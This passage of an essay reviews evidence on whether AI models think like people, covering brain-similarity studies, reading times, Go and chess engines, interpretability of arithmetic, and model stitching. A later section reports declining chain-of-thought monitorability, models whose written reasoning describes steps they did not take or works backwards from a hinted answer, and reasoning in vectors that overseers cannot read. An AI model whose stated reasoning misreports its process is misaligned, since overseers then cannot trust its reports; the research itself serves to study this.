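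The 2023 study also found a way to reverse the trend. Linsley and colleagues trained six networks to classify images by relying on the parts that people in an online game had marked as most useful for recognising the object. These networks predicted the neurons' responses better than any of the others. Since their designs were standard, the mismatch seems to come mainly from how networks are trained.

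*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports the same reversal on three benchmarks. On one, networks got better at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where they explained roughly half of the variation in that activity. More accurate networks did worse. On another, a 2023 network that classified images more accurately than people was no better at predicting neural activity than a small network from 2019. The third compared the parts of an image that networks relied on with the parts people had marked. A network of middling accuracy matched best, and more accurate ones relied more on background textures and even labels in the picture. The third result is closer to evidence about the algorithm because it concerns what the network bases its answer on.

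More recent studies have found that similarity to the brain still rises. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained several versions of DINOv3, a vision model that learns from images without labels, and changed one factor at a time. They compared the models with fMRI recordings of eight people and with magnetic recordings (MEG) of four. Training raised the average correlation with fMRI from 0.03 to 0.09 in the largest model, which reached half of its final score after about 2% of the training. The models matched early visual areas first and the prefrontal cortex much later.

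Size had a smaller effect. Four versions with between 21 million and 1.1 billion weights scored 0.096, 0.101, 0.105 and 0.107, so making the model about fifty times larger raised the score by only 0.011. The kind of image also mattered. Raugel and colleagues trained versions on satellite pictures, microscope images of cells and ordinary photographs, and report the highest similarity for the largest models trained on the largest number of ordinary photographs. This fits the argument that models resemble people partly because their data come from people.

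*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that vision models that did better on ImageNet were more similar to each other and to human visual cortex. The typical model predicted about 60% of the predictable variation in some of the higher visual areas. Models whose representations of similar pictures varied in fewer directions also tended to do better on ImageNet and to be more similar to other models and to visual cortex. These are correlations across existing models, so they don't show that simpler representations cause the similarity.

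Gokce and colleagues' study is the largest of these, with more than 600 vision models and data from both monkeys and people. Similarity to the brain rose with more training data, larger models and more computing power, and then levelled off. They describe the trend with a curve that is roughly

score = E − A / Xᵅ

where X is the amount of training data, for instance, and E is the level at which the score flattens out. With A and α positive, this curve can never turn downwards, so fitting it could not have revealed a decline like the one Linsley and colleagues found. But Gokce and colleagues also plotted the scores directly against accuracy, and there too the scores flattened without falling. That plot averages over many brain areas and could hide a decline in one of them.

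The studies also differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Linsley and colleagues focused on the best scores networks reached at each level of accuracy, for one region of monkeys' brains. Raugel and colleagues compared models from a single family, using human recordings of the whole cortex. Species can't be the whole explanation, because Gokce and colleagues included recordings from the same region in monkeys. The studies agree, however, that improving a good vision model now adds little to its similarity to the brain, and may reduce it. When Gokce and colleagues trained one model further on brain recordings, its average score rose only from 0.529 to 0.535, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%.

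### Reading times

People slow down at words they don't expect. Language models assign a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can compute how unexpected each word is to a model. The measure is called *surprisal*:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

A word with a probability of ¼ has a surprisal of 2, and one with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6. To test a model, researchers first predict reading times from simple features such as word length. They then add the model's surprisal values and measure how much the prediction improves.

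*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) tested how much 17 models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion weights, improved predictions of human reading times. One set of reading times came from 181 people who pressed a button to see each word of a story, and the other from the eye movements of ten people reading newspaper editorials. In all three families, the larger the model, the less it improved the predictions.

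The larger models' errors were mainly on nouns, adjectives and especially names, which people read more slowly than the models' surprisal predicted. Oh and Schuler attribute this to large models having memorised so much text that they can predict words that would surprise a person. A model trained on thousands of articles about a minor politician can easily predict the surname from the first name, but most readers can't. A follow-up, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), varied model size and the amount of training data separately. Most models fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, and their predictions then diverged from people's expectations.

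Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, replied that these studies had looked only at the models' final layers. A language model turns its last layer's activity into probabilities for the next word. Applying the same conversion to earlier layers, as if the model had stopped there, gives a surprisal for each layer. Kuribayashi and colleagues did this for 21 models of up to 66 billion weights, on 15 sets of human data, and found that the inner layers of larger models predicted the human data at least as well as smaller models did.

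Which layers worked best depended on the task. On two of the three sets of button-pressing data, layers between a fifth and two-fifths of the way through the models improved the prediction more than twice as much as the last fifth of layers did. On the third set, the last fifth did better. Later layers also did better on the "maze" task, in which people choose between two next words and so have to process each word more fully before moving on. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that early layers correspond to quick, shallow reading and later layers to slower processing of meaning.

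The pattern is less clear for the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. With the simple conversion, the first fifth of the layers fitted one N400 dataset best, but with a version trained separately for each layer, the last fifth did. Large models also have more layers to search for a good fit, which by itself can favour them, as it did in the comparisons between vision and language models. Still, the reply seems right that a large model's final predictions diverge from human expectations while some of its intermediate predictions don't, so the divergence in output doesn't mean that the whole model has become less human-like. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) reports another internal match, between human reading times and a number inside a non-transformer language model that can be interpreted as the time the model spends on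 each word.

### Language models and the meaning of words

López-Cardona and colleagues cite three recent fMRI studies in which larger language models predicted brain activity better, and conclude that the evidence supports convergence. Two other studies in their review complicate this conclusion. Larger models give the encoding model more numbers to work with, and when Lin and colleagues controlled for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same design, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, was already almost as similar to the brain as models trained on billions, although the further training made models better at predicting text.

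In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), Hong, Shao and Feng tested whether models capture the meaning that passes from a speaker to a listener. They used MEG to record the brain activity of one person telling eight stories in Mandarin, about an hour in total, and then of 22 people listening to the stories. Separately, 20 people and five language models (GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) rated 766 nouns and verbs from the stories on ten dimensions: perception, movement, space, time, socialness, animacy, emotion, attention, causality and drive.

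Hong and colleagues first used the ratings to predict the speaker's brain activity, then used that predicted activity to predict the listeners' brain activity. Ratings that capture the shared meaning should improve both predictions. By this overall measure, the models' ratings did as well as the human ones, and both did better than random ratings.

The similarity was weaker in the details. For each set of ratings, Hong and colleagues measured how similar the brain patterns predicted from the ten dimensions were to one another, then compared the result with the one from human ratings. Larger models came closer to the human pattern, but size rank explained only 21% of the variation in similarity. Animacy was furthest from the human pattern. Emotion had the least overlap with what the human ratings explained, and the overlap did not increase with model size. Hong and colleagues also list socialness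 among the largest gaps. They attribute all three gaps to the models' lack of a body and a social life, a reasonable guess that the study did not test.

OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models, so Hong and colleagues ordered the five by outside estimates, and "larger" here means little more than "later in a series of five". The people and models also rated each word on its own, while the listeners heard the words in a story. The study used the ratings that models gave when asked, not the activity inside them, so it shows that the models' answers about meaning resemble people's but provides little evidence about the models' internal representations.

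### Centaur and human choices

Researchers can also train a model directly on human behaviour. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), by Marcel Binz and colleagues, describes Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B trained further on descriptions of 160 psychology experiments that included more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. The experiments covered gambling, memory, learning and similar tasks. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than established psychological models did. It also predicted choices well when the cover stories changed and in some entirely new tasks. After the extra training, its internal activity predicted human brain activity better. Binz and colleagues see Centaur as a step towards a single model of human cognition.

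Critics argue that Centaur reproduces people's choices but not how they make them. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people recall about seven. When Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an instruction to always pick a certain option, Centaur often still chose as people had in the original experiment. It had apparently learned patterns in the data that had little to do with understanding the task.

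The new tasks count in Centaur's favour, because a model that had only memorised its training data would fail them. But a model could generalise well across typical psychology experiments and still reach its answers differently from people. The memory test suggests that Centaur lacks at least one basic human limit. Centaur is also weak evidence about convergence, because Binz and colleagues trained it to match people. It shows that developers can make a language model's choices more human-like, but it doesn't show that models grow more human-like as they become more capable.

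### Models trained on brain recordings

Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Brain*, asked whether networks trained on brain recordings also converge. They compared 14 EEG-trained models from five families on recordings of six people who watched three hours of the television series *The Big Bang Theory*. EEG models have no standard measure of ability, so they measured ability by how well each model's representations could predict common features of the signal, such as its power in different frequency bands.

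EEG signals and television scenes both change gradually, so two series of representations can look similar just because neighbouring moments resemble each other. Shuffling the moments at random would destroy this smoothness and underestimate the similarity expected by chance. Waehner and colleagues estimated this chance level by sliding one whole series along the other, which keeps both series smooth but pairs each moment with the wrong scene. Larger EEG models in one family were more similar to a vision model, but the chance level also rose with size, and the gap between the two did not consistently increase.

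Better EEG models were more similar to models from other EEG families, on both the neighbour score and CKA. The number of weights did not reliably predict this similarity. Better EEG models also had a higher CKA with language models and, less consistently, with vision models, but their neighbour scores with these models did not show the same trend. The reverse was true of vision and language models, where agreement about neighbours survived the correction for chance and the trend in CKA mostly didn't. The study used 14 models and six people, so this difference may not replicate. It also compares models of brain data with each other and with other AI systems, so it can't show directly whether AI is becoming more like the brain.

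### The level and domain of each result

| Study | Domain | What it compares | As models improve, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linsley and colleagues, 2023 | Vision | Representation | falls at high accuracy |
| Linsley and colleagues, 2025 | Vision | Representation, and the parts of an image used | falls at high accuracy |
| Raugel and colleagues | Vision | Representation | rises slightly with size |
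| Yu and colleagues | Vision | Representation | rises |
| Gokce and colleagues | Vision | Representation | rises, then levels off |
| Oh and Schuler | Reading | Behaviour | falls |
| Kuribayashi and colleagues | Reading | Behaviour and the N400, with predictions from inner layers | holds steady or rises |
| Hong and colleagues | Word meaning | Models' ratings, with human ratings and brain activity | rises, except on some dimensions |
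| Binz and colleagues | Choices in experiments | Mainly behaviour | not a test of this |
| Waehner and colleagues | EEG | Representation, between AI models only | rises within EEG |

Newer models have replaced all the language models in the table. The reading-time studies used GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Pythia, which date from 2023 or earlier, and the newest model in Hong and colleagues' study was GPT-4.1. The classifiers in the 2023 vision study are also out of date, but DINOv3 is from 2025. The models in the reading-time studies were trained only to predict text, so those studies don't show how reinforcement learning affects a model's similarity to people.

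## Reasons to expect capable AI to move away from human ways of thinking

The argument that AI will become more like people depends partly on three conditions that developers can loosen: training by imitation, limits on time and memory like those people face, and the wide range of tasks that general systems have to do. Reinforcement learning, for example, drops the requirement to match what people did. When developers loosen any of these conditions, there is less reason to expect a system to think as people do.

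### Learning Go from people and from winning

The clearest comparison comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the game from its rules alone. It improved by repeating a cycle:

1. For each position, the network gives every legal move a probability, p, and makes an estimate, v, of who will win.
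2. A tree search uses these numbers to explore possible continuations, with 1,600 simulations per move. It returns to promising moves more often than to poor ones, and each move's share of the visits becomes its new probability, π.
3. The program chooses moves using π and plays both sides to the end of the game. The result, z, is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce this error, plus a small penalty on large weights:

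 (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ

The sum is over all moves a. Training brings the network's estimate closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to those of the search, so the next search starts from a better network.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games, using nearly the same formula. The main change was that the target, π, became 1 for the move the person had played and 0 for every other move. Suppose a person played move A, but the search made 20% of its visits to A and 80% to B. Training pushes the human-trained network towards A and the self-taught network mostly towards B. The table shows how often each network's top-ranked move matched the professional's.

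| Network | Trained on | Professional moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 blocks of layers | Human games, for three days | 54.3% |
| 20 blocks of layers | Its own games, for three days | 49.0% |
| 40 blocks of layers | Its own games, for 40 days | 51.3% |

The self-taught player beat the human-trained one within 24 hours of training, even though the human-trained one was better at predicting human moves. After three days of training, it won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues suggest that it may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different" from human play.

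The same figures also show a lot of agreement with professionals. A Go board has 361 points, yet a network that had never seen a human game chose the professional's move about half the time, though some of those moves were probably obvious. The larger network, which trained for longer, was closer to the professionals than the smaller one, so more self-play did not simply make its play less human. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered several standard corner sequences before it came to prefer previously unknown variations. But it learned ladders, long chains of captures that are among the first things people learn, much later in training.

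Developers have practical reasons to train AI without human examples. Silver and Hassabis (2017) note in *AlphaGo Zero* that human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. Even good examples may limit a system to the level of the people who produced them.

### Chess engines and Maia

Chess websites record millions of human games along with the players' ratings, so researchers can check how human a program's choices are. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, counted how often three kinds of program picked the move a person had played. Stockfish searched many continuations and judged them by rules written by experts. Leela learned by self-play, like AlphaGo Zero. Maia used a network similar to Leela's but learned from human games, 12 million for each version, and predicted the next move without search. The table gives each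 version's highest match rate with any group of players.

| Program | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 39.1% | 41.1% |
| Leela | 26.3% | 46.0% |
| Maia | 50.8% | 52.9% |

No program could score 100%, because people choose different moves in the same position. Each version of Maia was trained on players of a certain rating and did best on players near that rating. The engines showed no such pattern. One version of Leela matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Websites create easier opponents by limiting how far ahead Stockfish looks, but this doesn't make it play badly in the way people do. The strongest version was the best at predicting the moves of players at almost every level, including weak ones.

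These results count against the idea that greater strength alone makes AI less like people. Leela matched people's moves more often as it grew stronger, because its early versions played almost at random and its later ones found good moves that people also find. But it did not learn which mistakes people make, and Maia predicted even blunders better than Leela did. The strong engines did not converge on one style of play either. The strongest Leela agreed with the strongest Stockfish on 47% of moves but with the 1900 version of Maia on 63%, perhaps partly because Maia and Leela have similar networks.

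A better network design can make a chess program play more like a human or further exceed human strength, depending on what it is trained to do. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used one new design for both purposes. Trained on human games, it became Maia-3, which matches 57.1% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia on the same test. Trained on engine self-play, it made the already superhuman Leela more than 100 points stronger on the Elo rating scale, where weak players have about 500 points and the strongest people about 3,000.

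Human chess players become easier to predict as they improve. In tests reported in *Matilda* (2026), the larger version of Maia-3 matched 52.1% of the moves of players rated 900–1200 and 61.2% for those rated 2500–2800, but only 58.0% for those above 2800. This roughly fits Minsky's idea that minds agree where good solutions are rare. Rewarding an AI for winning should preserve that kind of agreement, but remove agreement on moves that people tend to play and that don't help it win.

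### Limits that machines do not share

Minsky expected aliens to think like us because they, too, would have limited space, time and materials. AI systems also have limits, but different ones. AlphaGo Zero took about 0.4 seconds per move to run 1,600 simulations, and it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Someone who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. Human players therefore rely on proverbs, named patterns and a few carefully chosen lines of play, which a machine may not need.

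People and language models also differ in working memory. People can hold only about seven digits in mind, so they group things into larger units and write down intermediate results. A language model can refer back to any word of a long document while it works. A method that requires tracking hundreds of separate items at once is useless to a person but may be practical for a model.

A trained network is a list of numbers, which a computer can copy exactly. Nobody can copy a chess master's brain, so every new player has to learn from books, teachers and practice. Human knowledge therefore tends to take forms that one person can explain or show to another. Copies of a network can pool what they learn without explaining it, so an idea that nobody could put into words would spread among them as easily as any other. During AlphaGo Zero's training, for example, 64 processors each worked on 32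 positions at a time, and their results all went into one set of weights.

A predictor with unlimited computing power could predict human text by simulating every possible world in full and keeping the ones that fit the text so far. It would have the same data and goal as an ordinary language model, but it would not need rough concepts such as "chair" or "angry", which people use because they can't track every atom. Data and goals therefore don't determine how a mind works unless its resources are also fixed.

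Real systems are far from that extreme, and the argument from hardware has little direct evidence behind it. Faster hardware could run human-like steps sooner. The closest thing to a measurement comes from Maia, whose match with people fell by 5 to 10 percentage points when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added even a small tree search. Direct exchange also works only between copies of one network. Models with different starting weights have no ready-made way to share what they have learned except through their outputs.

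### Systems with a single job

Huh and colleagues argued that every extra task rules out some representations, so general systems should become alike. By the same reasoning, a narrow system can use a wider range of representations. A program that only has to tell wolves from dogs could check for snow if the wolves in its training pictures usually stood in snow. A general system would gain much less from that shortcut because it has to recognise wolves in zoos and dogs on ski slopes.

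Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, a vision model trained on pictures with captions, was more similar to language models than other vision models were, but became less similar after further training on the single task of sorting ImageNet pictures into categories. This is weak evidence that models learn shortcuts, because learning from captions had probably raised CLIP's similarity, and the extra training may only have undone that. The accurate image classifiers in Linsley and colleagues' study are a better example of shortcuts, because they relied on background textures and even labels in the picture.

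This pressure matters less for chatbots, which have to do many things, than for systems that design chips or forecast demand. But a general model can pass tasks to a specialised program, and the combination may reach answers through steps no general mind would take.

### Familiar explanations, unfamiliar arithmetic

Unfamiliar methods can also appear inside a model that learned from human text and speaks like a person. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, but it had combined an estimate near 92 with a last digit of 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two routes together favour 95. The estimate only has to be within about five of the true sum. For the last digit, Anthropic found an internal feature that responds to a final 6 and a final 9, much as a person recalls that six and nine make 15.

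This feature also works in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. It became active when the model was about to give the year for a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995, which is the same sum apart from the century. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998, which shows that the model was using the feature to work out the date.

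Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a different method in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 back into February. It narrows down the sum with several circles, as did the small networks that learned to add hours on a clock. Here the circles represent the remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Goodfire tested this account by moving the model's activity around the circles, which changed the month it named. These shifts in activity were many times larger than any that occur naturally, so Goodfire calls the account incomplete.

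Few people would count months this way, but mathematicians would recognise the technique. Goodfire suggests a reason that Minsky would have liked. A network has a limited number of weights, so it helps to reuse one adding mechanism for numbers, days and months. If that is right, limited resources led the model to reuse a mechanism without making its method any more human.

The online essay *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* argues that a system can predict something well without working the same way. A programmer can predict what a piece of Python code will print without tracing the machine instructions a computer would run. Similarly, a model could predict what people write without taking the steps that led them to write it. The essay also argues that similar mistakes are weak evidence of a similar process, because two systems of about equal ability can fail on the same hard problem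 for different reasons.

One commenter replied that language models do something close to making snap judgements, as people do, and proposed a test. Researchers could train a person and a network on the same unfamiliar but partly predictable sequence, played to the person as sound and given to the network as tokens, and see whether the same later parts surprise both. The test would be fair because neither would have learned the sequence from human text.

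The tracing work supports the commenter in some cases. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku first activated features for Texas and then reached Austin. When Anthropic replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer became Sacramento. The model also picked possible rhymes for a line of verse before writing the line, as a poet might, although the researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only at the end. So a single model can use some methods that people would recognise and others that they wouldn't. These are case studies of two fairly small models from 2024, and they can't show whether unfamiliar methods become more common as models improve.

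### Why written reasoning can drift

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. They first learned to do this from human explanations, so the reasoning starts as ordinary prose. Suppose a model solves the same problem twice, once in full sentences and once in clipped fragments with its own abbreviations. Both attempts reach the right answer and earn the same reward, so training does not favour the sentences. If the fragments succeed slightly more often, or if developers penalise length, training makes fragments more likely. Over many rounds, the writing can move away from plain language while the answers improve. This will not necessarily happen, because training will preserve plain steps wherever they help the model find the answer.

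In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether better models write reasoning that is harder to follow. They collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic problems. They gave two much weaker models increasingly long portions of each piece, from a small opening fraction to the whole, and asked them to finish the problem. They measured how useful the reasoning was to the weak models by how often those models succeeded.

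More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39 that barely changed after correcting for length. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate at 81%, ranked 11th out of 12 for usefulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was also among the most accurate at 70%, ranked first, so a model can be both accurate and legible.

The test measures what helps small language models, which may differ from what people find easy to follow. People also skip steps. An expert who leaves out the obvious parts of a proof is hard for a beginner to follow, but may still be thinking much as other experts do.

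The companies with the strongest models reported changes in their models in 2026. Davies and Bearman (2026) collected these reports in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. OpenAI wrote that its GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning that its written reasoning reveals less about what the model is doing. OpenAI also said that the range of tasks Astra can do without written reasoning had "greatly expanded". Google DeepMind called the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than that of earlier models but still "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful Claude models.

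These reports describe written reasoning that becomes less informative without turning into gibberish. Gemini's reasoning can be readable and still reveal less than it used to, and Astra can leave more of the work out of the text. A model that works through more steps without writing them down is in one way more like a person, since people also stop talking themselves through a task once they have mastered it. But readers then have less evidence about which method the model used, and the arithmetic examples show that it may not be the one they expect.

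A model's readable reasoning can also misdescribe how it reached its answer. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily work out, its written reasoning described a calculation that they found no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and made up steps that led there. But when they asked for the square root of 0.64, the steps it wrote matched the ones it took.

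### Reasoning in vectors

A model could also reason without words at all. An ordinary language model writes its reasoning in a loop:

1. The last layer produces a *vector*, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers.
2. The model turns this vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
3. It chooses one token and discards the rest of the distribution.
4. That token becomes the next input to the first layer.

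The third step discards a lot of information. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, one choice can convey at most 17 bits, because 2¹⁷ = 131,072. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold up to 65,536 bits, though much of that capacity may go unused. When producing later tokens, the model can look up some of its earlier internal activity, but the chosen token is the only route from the last layer back to the first.

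A model that reasons in vectors skips the second and third steps and feeds the last layer's vector directly back into the first layer. Suppose it is finding its way through a maze, and (1, 0) stands for "left" and (0, 1) for "right". If it has to write a word, it must choose one turn. A vector such as (0.6, 0.4) lets it keep both options, with a slight preference for left, so the next pass can work on both at once.

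Some research models reason in vectors instead of words. A related design, the looped transformer, passes its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token, so the model still writes words but can compute more between them. Davies and Bearman cite media reports that GPT-6 Astra uses such a design, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed. They add that nobody has confirmed that any leading model reasons in vectors. Developers have an incentive to build one that does, because models could be faster and more capable if they did not have to put their reasoning into words.

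Reasoning in vectors would affect AI's likeness to people more than clipped prose would. A model can learn to write its reasoning by imitating human explanations, but there are no human examples of reasoning in a network's vectors. Unless developers supply a target, such as steps translated from written examples, only the final answer would shape what those vectors contain. However, people don't think entirely in words, and a brain passes rich patterns of activity from one moment to the next, so reasoning in vectors could be closer to human thought in form, though much harder for people to read.

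### What holds models near human ways of thinking

Language models still start from human text, which pulls them towards human categories whatever training comes next. AlphaGo Zero shows what can happen without such a start, but its method needed a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, and few human activities have these. Where people have to judge the result, as with an essay or medical advice, the reward depends on human preferences.

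Developers can also train for readability. They could reward a model when a weaker model can follow its steps, and the example of Kimi-K2-Thinking suggests that this need not ruin its accuracy. They would have to do this deliberately, because Roytburg and colleagues found that the scores of existing open reward models, which rate outputs during training, did not track usefulness to weaker models. A reward for readable text would also act on the text but not necessarily on the computation behind it. For example, Claude's account of carrying the 1 was readable but did not match how it had added the numbers.

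Finally, the need to produce work that people can use puts much more pressure on a model's outputs to be understandable than on the steps that lead to them. Engineers have to maintain software, and a doctor needs reasons for a diagnosis as well as its name. People may even learn a new concept from such outputs. But a model can produce usable outputs by steps that people can't follow. The chess engine Leela plays ordinary moves that anyone can make on a board, and a grandmaster may still be unable to tell why it chose them.

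## Joining two different networks with a learned translator

Networks with unrelated starting weights might still exchange information if a translator converted one network's internal code into the other's. Connecting them unit by unit would rarely work, because their units don't correspond. Researchers have tested how much translation two networks need, mostly on image classifiers and text-embedding models.

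### What makes two codes compatible

Suppose the first half of network A encodes each picture as two numbers, and the second half of network B takes two numbers as input, normally from B's first half.

| Picture | A's code | B's code |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Wolf | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Teapot | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, −0.6) |

B's second half classifies a picture as an animal if the second number is above 0.7. If it gets A's codes instead of B's, it is wrong about all three pictures. But each of B's codes is A's code rotated by a quarter turn:

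(x, y) → (−y, x)

With a translator that applies this rule, B's second half gets all three pictures right. The rotation doesn't change how similar the pictures are to each other. In both codes, multiplying matching numbers and adding the results gives a similarity of 0.8 for the dog and the wolf, 0 for the wolf and the teapot, and −0.6 for the dog and the teapot.

A rotation is one kind of *linear* translator, in which each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Other linear translators stretch some directions or drop them. Some codes need a more complex translator. If A stored the hours of a clock as the numbers 1 to 12 and B stored them as positions around a dial, a linear translator could only place them along a straight line, but a small network could bend that line into a circle. If A gave dogs and wolves the same code, no translator could recover the difference between them.

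A few pairs of networks need no translator. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared text-embedding models, three of which were built on the same earlier language model, BERT. They took one model's representation of a text and looked for the closest match among another model's representations of 8,192 texts. The closest match was the same text at least 99% of the time when both models were built on BERT, but almost never when the two models were built on different bases. This resembles the owl experiment, in which a preference passed only between models with the same starting point.

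### How model stitching works

*Model stitching* tests whether a simple translator is enough. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). To join A to B:

1. Train both networks separately, then freeze their weights.
2. Cut both networks. Keep the layers of A before the cut and the layers of B after it.
3. Put a *stitching layer*, s, between them. In image networks this is usually a linear map that treats every position in the picture in the same way.
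4. Train only the stitching layer, by gradient descent, to make the joined network's answers correct.
5. Test the joined network on new pictures and compare its error with that of B alone.

The joined network and its *stitching penalty* are:

joined(x) = B_back( s( A_front(x) ) )

penalty = error of the joined network − error of B

A penalty near zero means that B's later layers can work from A's representation about as well as from B's own.

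Lenc and Vedaldi used the later layers of AlexNet, an image classifier that got 43% of ImageNet pictures wrong on its own. They joined these to early layers from networks trained on ImageNet, on a collection of photographs of places, or on both. Without a stitching layer, the joined networks were wrong more than 99% of the time. The table shows the error rates with a stitching layer.

| Layers replaced | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on both | Trained on places |
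|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

The first layers were interchangeable regardless of the training data, which mattered much more for the fifth layer. Even 65% accuracy is far better than guessing among 1,000 categories.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, found smaller increases in error. Networks that differed only in their random starts could be joined at any layer with at most 3% more errors. Joining a network trained without labels to one trained with labels added at most 5%. They also found that the early layers of a network trained on 25,000 pictures improved a network trained on 10,000.

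Stitching can succeed even when a similarity score is low. In one of these comparisons, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%. One possible reason is that CKA is affected by everything in a representation, including features that B doesn't use, while a stitching layer can discard those features.

The stitching layer has to be simple, or it could learn the task itself and hide any mismatch. Bansal and colleagues checked this by attaching the early layers of an untrained network, and the penalty was high, especially when the cut came later in the network. When they retrained all the later layers instead of a single stitching layer, the penalty no longer showed whether the early layers were trained or random.

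The training target matters too. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) distinguishes training the translator on the task from training it to reproduce the activity that B's own early layers would have produced. Lenc and Vedaldi found that the two can give different results when they trained translators inside AlexNet to undo the effect of turning a picture upside down. In the deeper layers, the translators that reproduced the original activity more closely led to more classification errors than those trained on the task. So a translator can match most of the activity and still lose the part that the next layers depend on.

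### Describing each item by its distance from landmarks

Networks can also avoid the need for a trained translator by describing each item through its relations to a shared set of examples, called anchors. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, replaced each representation x with a list of its similarities to the anchors' representations:

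r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₖ))

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two representations, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the example of A and B, with the dog and the teapot as anchors, the wolf's relative representation is (0.8, 0) in both networks. Rotating or rescaling all of a network's representations together doesn't change these numbers.

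Moschella and colleagues tested the idea on FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of word representations trained on different data. Before conversion, the two representations of the same English word had an average cosine of 0.01, so they were essentially unrelated. After conversion, with 300 random words as anchors, the average was 0.86. The finer details still differed. Of all the words in the two models' lists of a word's ten nearest neighbours, only 34% to 39% were in both.

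The method aligns the codes without training, but someone must know which 300 items in one system correspond to which 300 in the other.

### A linear map from pictures to language

The networks in these tests mostly took the same kind of input. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), Merullo and colleagues trained a single linear layer to turn a vision model's representation of a picture into input for a language model, which then had to write a caption. They reasoned that if the two models organise concepts in the same way, a linear map should be enough to pass visual information from one to the other. According to Koepke and colleagues, such a simple map could connect the two models without retraining either one.

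A linear map can work despite the low similarity scores between vision and language models if the two models encode the same attributes and only weight them differently, because the map can correct the weights. Captioning is also an easy test. A language model can write a plausible sentence from little more than "dog" and "beach", so a good caption doesn't show that the language model received all the details of the picture.

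### Translating without paired examples

All these methods used examples whose correspondence or correct answer the researchers knew. Sometimes two networks can be matched without such examples, using only the pattern of similarities within each. Suppose the three pictures in the table had lost their labels. In each network, one pair has a similarity of 0.8 and another has −0.6, and the picture that belongs to both pairs must be the dog. The other two pictures can then be identified by their similarity to the dog.

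Jha and colleagues used this kind of structure to translate between text-embedding models. Their translator, vec2vec, learned from a million texts encoded by one model and a million different texts encoded by the other. They trained it to produce representations that were hard to distinguish from real ones, returned roughly to the starting point when translated back, and preserved the similarities between texts.

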